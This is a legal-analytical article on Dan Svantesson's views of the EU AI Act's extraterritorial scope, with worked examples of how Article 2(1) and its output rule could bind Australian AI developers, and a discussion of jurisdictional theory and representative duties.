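# Dan Svantesson on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act and what it means for Australia

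## Svantesson's work and the parts of the AI Act it concerns

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It governs how companies and public bodies build, sell and use AI systems in the EU, and some of its duties apply to people with no office, staff or servers there. Dan Jerker B. Svantesson, a professor of law at Bond University in Queensland, examined when the Act would apply to Australians in *The European Union Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). He wrote the article for the *Alternative Law Journal* when the Act was still a proposal.

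Svantesson works on internet jurisdiction (which country's courts and laws govern what people do online) and data privacy. He completed his doctorate on private international law and the internet at the University of New South Wales in 2004. According to his Bond University staff profile, *Prof Dan Svantesson*, he held an Australian Research Council fellowship from 2012 to 2016 and was the first managing editor of the journal *International Data Privacy Law*. Bond University says the fellowship project started from the premise that "a global Internet presence comes with a global legal risk exposure".

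### Private international law and extraterritorial reach

Private international law is the set of rules that decide how courts handle cross-border disputes, including whether they enforce foreign judgments. Despite the name, much of it is national law and differs from country to country. Svantesson's *Private international law and the Internet* divides the subject into four questions: when a court should hear a lawsuit, which state's law it should apply, when a court that could hear the case should decline to do so, and whether other countries will recognise the judgment.

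Svantesson's *AI and Private International Law* (2024) illustrates the difficulty with an example. If someone in Greece emails someone in Malta about the activities of a third person in Australia, the laws of three countries bear on the message. If the writer instead posts the information on an American social media site where they have "friends" in 100 countries, the laws of a vast number of countries may bear on it, even though the writer has done almost the same thing.

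If the Australian finds the email defamatory and sues at home, the Australian court has to decide whether it may hear a claim against a sender in Greece, which country's law governs the claim, and whether it should leave the matter to the Greek courts. If the Australian wins, a Greek court may later have to decide whether to enforce the judgment. If the Australian court applies Australian law to something a person wrote in Greece, that law has extraterritorial reach, meaning that it applies to people or conduct outside the state's territory.

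Svantesson does not object to such reach in itself. Lawyers have traditionally tied jurisdiction to territory, but in *Reforming Jurisdiction*, Svantesson (2015) wrote that the flaws of this principle were increasingly obvious, particularly online. He also pointed to human rights, environmental and space law as areas where a state's responsibilities extend beyond its borders. So for him, the issue is which links between a state and conduct are strong enough to justify applying that state's law.

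Article 2(1) of the AI Act sets out whose conduct the Act covers, a matter that private international law also deals with. Svantesson therefore calls it "a private international law type provision", even though the Act is mainly a set of duties that regulators enforce. He considers it closely similar to Article 3 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, which also covers some organisations outside the EU.

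### His texts on the Act

Svantesson's six-page article *The European Union Artificial Intelligence Act* appeared online on 23 December 2021, eight months after the Act was proposed, and in print in March 2022. This account relies on its published abstract and keywords. According to the abstract, Svantesson introduces the proposal's main features, but chiefly aims to show why it matters to Australia and to examine the rules that decide when it applies to Australians. He considers it certain that the Act will affect Australia once in force, and urges Australians to pay attention early. The keywords, listed in a Masaryk University catalogue record, include extraterritoriality, jurisdiction, data privacy and "rep localisation", his term for rules that make a foreign company appoint a representative inside the market it serves.

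Svantesson was writing about a draft that differs from today's law. The proposal used the term "users" of AI systems, according to the Library of Congress summary (2021), where the adopted text has "deployers". The draft also lacked the current rules for general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), an official summary of the proposal, covers banned, high-risk and low-risk uses but no such rules. The article is evidence of what Svantesson thought worth raising in 2021, but its abstract is not enough to tell how he would read later provisions.

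Svantesson's main text on the adopted Act is his 2024 paper in the Greek law journal *Lex&Forum*. Only about two of its ten pages cover the AI Act, and he says he will not discuss the Act in any detail. His wider subject is how private international law deals with AI, mostly online, and whether AI might help private international law.

Svantesson lists six difficulties that lawyers already face on the internet:

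- They have not agreed which links justify applying a given country's law.
- Claims of jurisdiction spill over into countries that the claiming state had no right to affect.
- Several countries' claims may overlap, which at the extreme produces what he calls hyper-regulation.
- Some situations fall under no country's law at all.
- States claim jurisdiction broadly and then hesitate to enforce one another's judgments.
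- Nobody has settled what platforms and other intermediaries should have to do.

He argues that all six apply equally to AI, which adds little that is new. He describes the problems it raises as "New twists, but same old issues." AI can make it harder to find the right defendant, because complex products obscure who is to blame. It also raises questions about contracts that software helps to form, and about whether a supplier has "targeted" consumers in a particular country.

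Svantesson's best illustration is the question of where a company trains a model, which can matter in a copyright dispute. An Italian company might keep its model and training data on servers in the United States and Singapore, while the staff who work on the model are in India and Nigeria. A court could look for a centre of gravity, or could hold that the training happens in all of those places at once. Svantesson thinks only a lawyer would imagine that the training has a single location. Courts had the same trouble deciding where internet defamation takes place, and he doubts they will do any better at agreeing on a location for AI training.

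Svantesson also shows that Australian law can apply to conduct abroad. Under the Federal Court Rules, damage sustained partly in Australia can be enough to give the court jurisdiction. In *Sapphire Group v Luxotico* (2021), an Australian candle company sued over a trade mark that a former employee had registered in China, and the New South Wales court reasoned that an Australian company which loses money suffers the loss in Australia. Svantesson applies this reasoning to AI. If an American developer trained a system on an Australian company's data, the company might be able to sue in Australia for intentional infliction of economic harm by unlawful means, even if the training was lawful under American law. He leaves open whether a court would agree. Intention looks like the hardest part to prove because, unlike a former employee who registers a rival's trade mark, a developer collecting data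 from much of the web usually has no particular victim in mind.

Svantesson thinks it would be misguided to put off work on private international law on the grounds that AI poses no special problem for it. He argues that cross-border disputes about AI are unavoidable, and that if the problems are old, lawmakers can learn from earlier attempts to deal with them. His warning comes from data privacy, where almost everyone concentrated at first on the substance of the rules and noticed the cross-border side only later, commonly because they were disappointed with enforcement abroad. The argument is persuasive as far as it goes, but it rests on analogy. Svantesson himself notes that very few publications deal directly with private international law and AI, so there was little to test it against.

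The paper's second, more speculative proposal is an AI system that would identify every national rule bearing on a given activity and perhaps reconcile those that conflict. Svantesson concedes that this belongs to "the territory of hype" and that in 2024 nobody was close to building it.

A third text is *Adjusting to Cyberspace* (2026), a chapter on reforming private international law in a volume of *Scandinavian Studies in Law*. Bond University dates it to May, while a Swedish index of legal publications dates it to July.

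### What the Act requires, and of whom

The Act can impose heavy duties or hardly any on those it covers, depending on the system. It sorts systems by the risk of their intended use, and the European Commission describes four levels of risk.

The top level consists of nine banned practices, such as social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. The second level covers high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who can get a loan, and AI safety components in products such as surgical robots. Developers of these systems must assess risks, control the quality of their data, keep logs and documentation, and make human oversight possible. The third level requires disclosure, so that people know when they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. Everything else, including spam filters and most of the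 AI now in use in the EU, is minimal-risk.

The Act places very little burden on providers and deployers of minimal-risk systems. One duty they still have, under Article 4, is to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) softened this duty, so they do not have to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

Four roles matter for an Australian business:

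- A **provider** develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Charging nothing for it makes no difference, as the law firm guide DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* points out.
- A **deployer** uses an AI system under its own authority, other than in a personal, non-professional activity.
- An **importer**, under Article 3 of the Act, is a person or firm in the EU that places on the market a system bearing the name of someone established outside it.
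- An **authorised representative** is a person or firm in the EU that accepts a written mandate to carry out a provider's duties there.

The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* gives the example of a CV-screening tool. The tool's developer is the provider, and a bank that uses it is a deployer. The same organisation can be both, and providers have most of the obligations.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. A model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as an interface. The model's provider must document it, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation.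 The European Commission explains that providers of such models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

Article 99 of the Act caps fines at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for banned practices, €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information. The cap is normally the higher of the two figures, but for small and medium-sized firms it is the lower. The 2026 amendment extended the lower cap to somewhat larger companies, except for banned practices. Providers of general-purpose models face a separate cap of 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. Because the percentages are based on worldwide turnover, a company with few European customers can still face a large maximum fine.

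### The timetable

The table lists Svantesson's texts alongside the history of the Act. The adoption dates come from European Sources Online, and the dates on which the rules start to apply come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 23 December 2021 | Svantesson's article appears online (in print March 2022) |
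| 13 March and 21 May 2024 | Parliament and Council adopt the Act |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2024, issue 2 | Svantesson's paper appears in *Lex&Forum* |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply |
| May or July 2026 | Svantesson's chapter "Adjusting to Cyberspace" appears |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation, enters into force |
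| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure duties apply, and the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban applies, on AI systems that produce non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties apply for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties apply for high-risk AI in regulated products |

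Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, a department of the Commission, has been able to demand technical documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, order corrections and impose fines. Svantesson wrote the 2024 paper before these powers took effect. He expected an EU law on liability for AI "soon", but DLA Piper reports that the Commission withdrew the proposed law in 2025.

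The Digital Omnibus affects his argument more. When he wrote, most high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The legislators postponed them to the two later dates in the table because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The delay covers all of Chapter III, Section 3, including Article 22, which requires providers outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative for high-risk systems. This is the "rep localisation" duty Svantesson criticises, and it will not bind any Australian provider before December 2027. The same regulation changed other paragraphs of Article 2 but not Article 2(1), so the rules on who falls under the Act are still the ones he discussed in 2024.

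## When the AI Act applies to Australian developers and users

Article 2(1) of the AI Act lists the links with the EU that bring someone under the Act, three of which matter most to people and companies in Australia. Point (a) covers providers who put an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are. Point (b) covers deployers established or located in the EU. Point (c), the output rule, covers providers and deployers outside the EU where "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union", in the current text published by the compliance firm Holistic AI as *Article 2*.

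### The three links

Point (a) works like the EU's product safety rules. An Australian toymaker that sells in France has to meet EU standards, and so does an Australian company that sells an AI system there.

Point (b) depends on where the deployer is. It covers an Australian company's French subsidiary and any European business that buys AI from Australia, but not a company that operates only in Sydney.

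Point (c) can apply even if the system never enters the EU. The Act's definition of an AI system gives predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as examples of output, so a credit score or a shortlist of job applicants would count as output. Point (c) covers AI systems but not general-purpose models, so it doesn't apply to an Australian firm that releases such a model without offering it in the EU, although a company that builds a system on the model might be covered.

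The output rule has hardly changed since Svantesson first wrote about the Act. The April 2021 proposal already applied to people in other countries whenever the output was used in the Union, with no further condition. Article 2(1) of the proposal had much the same three points as the adopted text, but it referred only to where "users", now called deployers, were located, and the adopted text also refers to where they are established. The legislators added importers, distributors, product manufacturers, authorised representatives and affected persons in the EU.

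Some Australians who meet one of these tests are still exempt. The Act excludes systems developed solely for scientific research, most development work before a system reaches the market, and individuals' personal, non-professional use. It also excludes open-source systems, with three exceptions. Crowe and Kapilan (2024), in *EU regulates AI*, an article for clients of the Australian law firm MinterEllison, mention those for banned and high-risk systems. The third covers systems subject to the disclosure and marking duties in Article 50, so an open-source chatbot or image generator can still fall under the Act.

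### Svantesson's objection to the output rule

Svantesson considers the output rule arguably the most complex part of Article 2(1), but he accepts its rationale as "clear and fair enough". The legislators explained that rationale in recital 22, which the Irish law firm William Fry summarises in *A Practical Guide to the Extraterritorial Reach of the AI Act*. They worried that a company in the EU could hire a firm abroad to run a high-risk system and send back only the results. Without the output rule, that firm could affect people in Europe but have no obligations under the Act.

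Svantesson worries that the rule also reaches "perhaps further than intended". He gives the example of an AI system outside Europe that generates new sounds for music software. Someone in the EU may use those sounds, and he finds it odd that the Act would then apply. He adds that this use is harmless and not high-risk, so there might be no problem in practice, but he still finds such a broad reach hard to justify.

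Recital 22 is narrower than the article. It refers to output "intended" to be used in the Union, so it might not cover the maker of the sounds, who may have had no such intention. But recitals, the numbered explanations that come before the articles of an EU law, are not binding. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a recital cannot justify departing from the articles, and in *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005) that it cannot support an interpretation clearly contrary to an article's wording.

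A court can still use a recital to choose between two possible meanings, and "used in the Union" is vague enough for an Australian company to argue that it means deliberate use. The drafting history weakens this argument. According to Benedikt Bartylla, in *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It*, the European Parliament had put the intention requirement in the article, and the negotiators moved it to the recital. A court could conclude that they did not want a binding condition. It could also conclude that they kept the intention wording because they still wanted it to guide interpretation. Bartylla found no explanation for the move.

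Compliance advice has tended to follow the article. The Future of Life Institute's *How will the EU AI Act affect my AI system?*, a questionnaire last updated in July 2025, asks providers and deployers whether their system's output is used in the EU, but not whether they intended it to be.

### Two narrower readings

Bartylla, a doctoral researcher at Philipps University Marburg, proposes a narrower meaning of "used in the Union". He starts with outsourcing, where a firm abroad runs a system for a client. He argues that the output is used in the EU if giving the client the system itself would have counted as placing it on the EU market.

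He treats it differently when a company abroad runs the system for its own purposes, such as an Australian employer assessing applicants for a job in Europe. He would then apply three tests in order:

1. If the system controls a physical environment, such as the temperature of a server farm, the output is used only where that environment is.
2. If another EU law covers the activity and deals with similar risks, the output is used in the EU only when that law applies. For credit this could be banking law, for recruitment discrimination law, and for much else the GDPR.
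3. In the remaining cases, the output is used where the person it affects is located.

The second test makes the most difference. EU banking law does not cover a relationship that the customer started with a foreign bank. If a Dutch resident approached an Australian bank for a loan on her own initiative, the AI Act would apply to the bank's credit model if her location were enough, but not on Bartylla's reading.

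Bartylla argues that lawmakers had already balanced protection against cross-border trade in these other laws, and that nothing suggests they meant the AI Act to upset that balance. He also thinks his reading would make the rule more predictable. Both points are reasonable, but the Act's text gives the second test little support. Lawmakers could have referred to the scope of the GDPR or banking law, but did not. A company would also have to work out whether another complicated law applied before it could tell whether the AI Act did.

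Bartylla's other limit concerns providers. A developer may owe duties because of what someone else does with the output. He considers this disproportionate if the developer has taken all reasonable steps to prevent use in the EU, such as displaying warnings.

The European Commission has since offered its own narrower reading, but only for Article 50. According to point 10 of its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised" use of the output should not by itself bring providers under the article's duties if their interactive or generative systems are not on the EU market. This is more generous than Bartylla's limit because the provider does not have to show that it tried to keep the output out of the EU. But the Commission adds that authorities may still find the output itself non-compliant, so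 the provider still faces some risk.

The Commission asks whether deployers outside the EU foresaw that people in the EU would receive the content. A deployer is not bound if the content arrives through channels that it could neither foresee nor control. However, the Commission treats a deployer that posts a deepfake on the open internet as having foreseen its use in the EU. On that view, a Perth car dealer that puts an AI-generated celebrity in an advertisement on its public website would have to label it under EU law, even if the dealer sells cars only in Western Australia. Svantesson objects to this sort of breadth, which here comes from guidance that otherwise narrows the rule.

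The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission cites no judgment to support its reading of the output rule.

### Illustration: a Melbourne firm sells CV-screening software to a German employer

Point (a) applies to the Melbourne firm because it supplies the system to a customer in the EU. The employer is a deployer under point (b). Neither the output rule nor the dispute over "intended" matters here.

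Recruitment is a high-risk use, so from December 2027 the firm will have all the duties of a provider, including making the system accurate and secure, and will also need an authorised representative in the EU. The employer will have its own duties under Article 26, such as following the firm's instructions and overseeing the system. Until December 2027, the firm's main duties are to support its staff's understanding of AI and to avoid banned features. It should be particularly careful with software that infers emotions from video interviews, since the Act bans most emotion recognition in the workplace.

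The main uncertainty is whether this product is high-risk. A tool that performs only a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs to a common format, can avoid that classification unless it profiles people, which software that scores applicants on their personal history would usually do. According to Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, the Commission's draft treats tools that materially influence employment decisions as potentially high-risk even when a person makes the final decision.

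Under the European Union's 2026 amendment, if the firm lawfully sells its first copy in the EU before the high-risk duties start, it can keep selling the same type without meeting those duties. A significant design change ends this exemption. Software companies change their products often, so it may not last long.

If the employer puts its own name on the software, the employer becomes the provider, and the Melbourne firm must give it documentation and technical help. If the firm keeps the software in Melbourne, screens the CVs itself and sends back a shortlist, the output rule applies instead of point (a).

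### Illustration: a Sydney firm sends credit scores to a Dutch bank

The Sydney firm runs its model in Australia and sends the bank only scores, so point (c) is the relevant link to the EU. This is very close to the outsourcing arrangement in recital 22. The firm knows that the bank will use the scores in the Netherlands, and Bartylla's test for outsourcing leads to the same result as the plain wording.

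The high-risk duties depend on who the borrowers are and what kind of loans they want. The Act lists systems that evaluate "the creditworthiness of natural persons" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026), so scores for companies fall outside that entry. The Commission's draft guidelines would narrow it further. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the draft links the high-risk label to essential services, which include mortgages but not premium credit cards. If the bank uses the scores for mortgages, the firm should expect high-risk duties from December 2027.

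It is less clear which duties those would be. To be a provider, a firm must place a system on the market or put it into service, and Article 3 defines both as acts that happen in the EU. The Sydney firm does neither, since it runs the model only in Australia. On a strict reading, it would only be a deployer, with much lighter duties. But the Commission treats developers outside the EU as providers when their systems' output is used in the EU. A court would probably agree, because the strict reading would leave the word "providers" in point (c) with almost no effect.

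The duty to appoint an authorised representative raises a similar problem. Article 22 requires a provider to appoint one before making a high-risk system "available on the Union market", but the Sydney firm never makes its system available there. Read literally, the output rule could impose most of the high-risk duties on the firm but not the duty to appoint a representative.

The bank may also be a deployer under point (b), even though the computers are in Sydney, if it chooses what the model should assess and how the scores affect its lending. In its guidelines on Article 50, the Commission considers that a deployer need not have technical control of a system if it decides how to use it and for what purpose. If the bank is a deployer, Article 27 would require it to assess the effect on borrowers' fundamental rights before it started using the model.

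### Svantesson's sound generator, placed in Brisbane

Suppose a Brisbane company uses its own AI system to create drum and synthesiser sounds, and licenses the sounds to an American maker of music software. A producer in Lisbon buys the software and uses the sounds in a song. Only the sounds have reached the EU, so point (c) again applies. If the company also offered the AI system to European musicians, point (a) would apply.

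Svantesson is right that this is not a high-risk use, but the company still has duties. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated. The Commission's definition of audio includes instrumental music and "other audio signals". The duty covers systems with one narrow purpose, and it still applies when the sounds are mixed with a human performance.

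The exemptions in the guidelines do not fit well either. One covers material used only inside a closed production process, but the Brisbane company delivers its sounds to an outside customer as finished products. Another covers technical output that stays within the provider's and deployer's organisations. A third covers sound that people hear immediately and nobody records, but music software is usually meant for recording. The Commission exempts very short sequences of letters, numbers and symbols, but has no matching exemption for very short sounds, such as a half-second drum hit.

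The duty applies only as far as marking is technically feasible, taking cost into account, and this limit may be the company's best argument. A half-second sound leaves little room for a watermark, which would have to survive changes of pitch, added effects and mixing with other tracks. The company would still need to explain what it could and could not do.

According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the marking duty began on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the EU market had until 2 December to comply. The American software maker would not share the duty if it only passed the sounds on, although the Commission encourages distributors to preserve the marks. The Brisbane company also uses the generator, which makes it a deployer, but it would have to label the sounds only if they were deepfakes. An imitation of a real singer's voice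 might be a deepfake, but an invented synthesiser sound almost certainly is not.

Whether the Act applies depends on what the company knew about where the sounds would be used, which Svantesson leaves open. If the American firm sells worldwide, use in the EU is easy to foresee and the Commission's exception is unlikely to help the company. If the licence excludes Europe and the American firm ignores it, the use is unauthorised. Bartylla's reading does not help the company in the first situation, because Article 50 systems generally fall under his third test, which he concedes applies EU law very broadly. His approach limits the rule more in credit and recruitment, where the risks are higher, than in Svantesson's harmless example.

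Svantesson's example is therefore stronger than he made it. He thought the rule's breadth might matter mostly in principle because the use is harmless, but the company may have to add a detectable mark to every sound it licenses. There is still a case for the duty, since people cannot tell where synthetic audio came from if foreign generators are exempt, but it is much stronger for imitation voices than for drum sounds.

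### What Australian developers can do

DLA Piper, in *Extra-territorial application of the AI Act* (2024), advised Australian organisations to interpret "output" broadly and to consider geo-blocking, which stops people in chosen countries from reaching a service. Geo-blocking can keep a system off the EU market, but it does little to stop customers from passing on the system's output. If the Brisbane company blocked European visitors from its website, its customers could still use its sounds in software sold in Lisbon.

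Licence terms are more useful for a company that does not want European business. A clause excluding the EU would help show that later use there was unauthorised, and it is also the kind of reasonable precaution Bartylla has in mind. But the company has to act consistently with the clause. If it collects royalties from European sales, it would have trouble calling those sales unforeseeable.

A company that wants European customers, wherever it is based, can sign the Commission's code of practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content and rely on it to show compliance. Companies that do not sign can comply in other ways, but the Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information. A developer can also use marking technology supplied by the maker of the underlying model, but remains responsible for ensuring that the marks meet the Act's requirements.

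## Whether the EU is justified in reaching so far

The output rule can impose duties on a Brisbane company that has never dealt with anyone in Europe. In a chapter of *Dataskyddet 50 år* (2024), Svantesson and Michał Czerniawski accept that data privacy laws must reach across borders to protect people effectively. But they think lawmakers must carefully balance the interests involved when deciding how far such a law extends.

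### Three conditions for jurisdiction

Since 2015, Svantesson has argued that a state may exercise jurisdiction only if it meets three conditions, unless international law obliges it to act:

1. There is a substantial connection between the matter and the state.
2. The state has a legitimate interest in the matter.
3. Exercising jurisdiction is reasonable, given the balance between the state's legitimate interests and other interests.

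A state that prosecutes a traffic offence on its own roads easily meets all three conditions. They matter more in disputed cases, such as when data is stored on a server in a country with which it has little other connection. Svantesson wants lawmakers to use the conditions to write more detailed rules for each field of law. Courts would keep the conditions in mind when interpreting those rules, but would not apply them directly.

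In *European Union Claims of Jurisdiction over the Internet* (2018), Svantesson used the conditions to assess Article 3 of the GDPR, which covers foreign organisations that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. He accepted that the EU had a legitimate interest but found it "highly questionable" whether the article applied only to cases with a substantial connection to the EU. He also thought the drafters had paid too little attention to other interests.

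The output rule in Article 2(1)(c) has the same weakness. The EU has a legitimate interest in how a Dutch bank decides who gets a mortgage, and a Sydney firm that supplies the bank's credit scores has a substantial connection to the Netherlands. The rule treats the Brisbane sound maker the same way, though the firm's only connection to the EU may be a choice made by a Lisbon musician it has never heard of.

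Horatia Muir Watt, a law professor at Sciences Po in Paris, doubted that the conditions would settle such cases. In *A Private (International) Law Perspective* (2015), a comment published by Cambridge University Press, she agreed with Svantesson that territory is a poor guide to jurisdiction, but said his proposal gave her a strong sense of déjà vu, because by the early 1970s American law on private disputes had already replaced territory with substantial connections, governmental interests and the wider interests of interstate commerce or the international order. She considered it "an illusion" to expect these ideas to be any easier to apply than territory. She also thought Svantesson should have gone further, because his framework still centres on states although multinationals, credit-rating agencies and standard-setters now hold much of the power.

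Muir Watt was discussing criminal jurisdiction, but her first objection applies equally to the AI Act. The Brisbane company cannot tell from the words "substantial connection" whether one song made in Lisbon is enough. One of Svantesson's own examples supports her. In 2018 the European Commission proposed rules on electronic evidence that expressly required a substantial connection to the EU, but the recitals counted targeting a single member state as one. Svantesson complained that this left the requirement with little meaning. His conditions are more useful to people drafting a law than to companies trying to work out whether it applies to them.

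### Market sovereignty

Svantesson's other test, which he proposed in *Sovereignty in International Law* (2014), is more concrete. Under it, states would consider who controls a market rather than where people, acts or things are. A state has "market sovereignty" over online conduct if it can effectively use "market destroying measures" in the market that conduct relates to. For example, without help from other governments, its courts could ban a foreign company from trading in the country, declare debts owed to the company unenforceable, or forbid residents to deal with it.

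Svantesson gives the example of a Brazilian dispute that began with a trespassing dog. A judge ordered Facebook to remove posts about the incident, and Facebook's Brazilian company replied that separate companies in the United States and Ireland controlled the content. The judge then threatened to have Brazilian telecoms companies block Facebook, and Facebook removed the posts.

Svantesson considers such measures fair because a company that dislikes a country's rules can leave that market and carry on elsewhere. If it stays, he argues, it "can hardly complain" about following the same laws as everyone else there. He has also suggested an international agreement under which states would use only these measures and stop threatening to arrest the executives of foreign internet companies. He added that states must not discriminate when using them. He admitted that the doctrine was underdeveloped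 and still needed a definition of "market".

In his 2024 paper, Svantesson wrote that Article 2(1) of the AI Act arguably contains examples of this thinking, and he compared it with two other tests. Australia's "carry on business" test is whether a foreign company does business in the country, and it helps determine which foreign organisations the Privacy Act 1988 covers. The American "minimum contacts" test, which dates from 1945, is whether a defendant has enough contact with a state for its courts to hear the case. The American test limits the power of courts, whereas the Privacy Act and the AI Act define who has duties under a statute. But Svantesson sees all of them as close to a test of whether someone is on the market, and he thinks countries may be converging on that test.

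Point (a) of Article 2(1) fits this idea well, since it depends on entering the EU market. The output rule fits less well. On Svantesson's account, market sovereignty is fair because companies can choose to stay out of a market, and the output rule can take that choice away. The Sydney firm can stop supplying its European customer, the bank, if it finds the Act too burdensome, but the Brisbane company has no European business to give up.

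The doctrine also favours states with large markets. Most companies would take a threat of exclusion from the EU seriously, but many would ignore the same threat from a small country. Gstrein and Zwitter (2021), in *Extraterritorial application of the GDPR*, similarly criticise the EU's data protection law because its reach depends on economic and political power, and argue that international cooperation would promote European values more sustainably. *Jurisdiction Unbound*, an article in the *European Journal of International Law*, is less critical. It argues that regulation by powerful countries may provide public goods that a divided world would otherwise lack, but also weakens the limits on jurisdiction that protect other states' sovereignty. Svantesson is open to the objection about market power because he treats effective control as a reason why jurisdiction is justified, when a state's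 ability to shut a company out does not show that it ought to.

Svantesson does propose a safeguard similar to *forum non conveniens*, the doctrine that lets a court decline a case it could hear because another court is better placed. The 2024 paper gives no details, but in 2018 he praised a possible model in the proposed rules on electronic evidence. Under those rules, a court could review an order that conflicted with foreign law, weighing each country's connection to the case, the interests on both sides and the consequences for the company. The AI Act has no comparable procedure, so an Australian company whose obligations under the Act conflicted with Australian law would have to rely on general principles, such as the EU's commitment to respect international law.

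### Hyper-regulation and the matrix

Even if each country's claim is reasonable, a company may face more laws than it can follow. In *Are we Stuck in an Era of Jurisdictional Hyper-Regulation?* (2018), Svantesson defined hyper-regulation as a situation in which the laws that purport to apply to someone are so complex that complying with them is impossible, and there is a real risk that at least some of them will be enforced. He thinks internet users have been in this position since about 2015.

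He devised a matrix to measure how much a particular law adds to the problem. It combines how much contact with a country triggers the law and what the law then demands. A law that requires people to file documents or appoint someone can catch those who have no idea that it applies. This is less likely with a law that only forbids certain acts, because people can often guess what it prohibits.

| Contact that triggers the law | Law only requires people to avoid illegal acts | Law requires active steps |
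|---|---|---|
| Passive online presence | Very high | Extreme |
| Low | High | Very high |
| Medium | Medium | High |
| High | Low | Medium |
| Active, substantial and ongoing | Very low | Low |

Svantesson placed the GDPR in the "low" row because it requires little contact. It contains both prohibitions and active duties, and he held that in such cases the active duties should determine the rating, so the GDPR was rated "very high".

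Svantesson did not apply the matrix to the AI Act in his 2024 paper, so the ratings below are this reference's own. As written, the output rule applies even if the company has no dealings with the EU. The closest row is "passive online presence", although this is debatable because someone in the EU must use the output. If the rule required the company to intend that use, as recital 22 suggests, it would resemble the GDPR's test for offering goods or services and belong in the "low" row.

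| Type of system | Output rule as written | If intention is required |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk, with active duties | Extreme | Very high |
| Minimal-risk, counting only the bans | Very high | High |

An intention requirement and a minimal-risk classification would therefore each lower the rating by one level. Together, they would lower it from "extreme" to "high".

The lower row favours the Act by leaving out the Article 4 duty on staff's understanding of AI, which requires active steps. Applied strictly, Svantesson's method for mixed laws gives minimal-risk systems the same ratings as high-risk ones. This is a flaw in the matrix, which treats a short staff training session the same as a full set of technical documents. The sound generator belongs in the upper row in any case, because its provider has to mark the output as AI-generated.

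### Different thresholds for different duties

Svantesson's remedy is to stop using a single threshold for a whole law. He introduced this idea in *A 'layered approach' to the extraterritorality of data privacy laws* (2013), and in 2018 he called the GDPR's single threshold "a major blunder". He would divide its rules into layers:

- **Abuse prevention** covers basic protections, such as the rule that an organisation needs a lawful ground for using personal data. These could reach far beyond the EU.
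- **Rights** include a person's right to see the data an organisation holds about them. These would require a closer connection.
- **Administration** covers duties such as appointing a data protection officer. These would require the closest connection of all.

Svantesson argued that this could benefit Europeans too. When the GDPR took effect, the *Chicago Tribune* blocked most European readers from its website. He thought consumers might have preferred foreign sites to remain available and follow the GDPR's main protections, even if those sites skipped some administrative duties.

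Under this approach, the AI Act's bans could have the widest reach. They would cover an Australian company that used a banned system to score people in Europe, even if the company had no other link to the EU. Disclosure duties and the right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions could apply to companies that knowingly affect people there. Registration and the duty to appoint a representative could apply only to companies on the EU market. The Brisbane company would probably not have to mark its sounds unless it sought European business.

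The Act already has some differences of this kind. Article 22 has a narrower trigger than the output rule, and the Commission's guidelines relax the marking duty for unforeseeable use in the EU. The guidelines only interpret the Act, but according to the abstract of a book chapter by Svantesson, the layered approach can guide the interpretation of laws as well as their drafting.

The approach is harder to apply to the main high-risk duties, because they are both administrative and protective. If the Sydney firm did not have to document how it built its credit model, a Dutch authority would struggle to find out whether the model discriminated against some borrowers. Lawmakers could put documentation in the layer for rights or abuse prevention, but the firm would then still have most of the paperwork Svantesson wants to limit.

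### The duty to appoint a representative

Svantesson's most specific objection is to Article 22(1), the duty to appoint an authorised representative for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 22* page, the representative must check that the provider has prepared the required documents and assessed the system's conformity. It must also keep documents available to the authorities for ten years, supply information on request and cooperate with investigations. If it has reason to believe that the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and tell the authorities.

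Svantesson argues that requiring foreign companies to appoint a local representative cannot work if every country does it. One representative covers the whole EU, and in 2018 he accepted that many companies might be willing to appoint one. But he asked what would happen if Afghanistan, Argentina and Australia each demanded one too, and doubted that internet companies would find it worthwhile. In 2024 he warned that such a system would threaten e-commerce in its current form.

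There are already signs of this. Since Brexit, the UK has had its own version of the GDPR duty to appoint a representative, as Bell notes in *Awareness of the legal duty to appoint a GDPR Representative increases*. (Bell works for DataRep, which sells representative services.) Friedl (2025), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, finds similar duties in EU rules on online platforms, cybersecurity, data sharing and medical devices.

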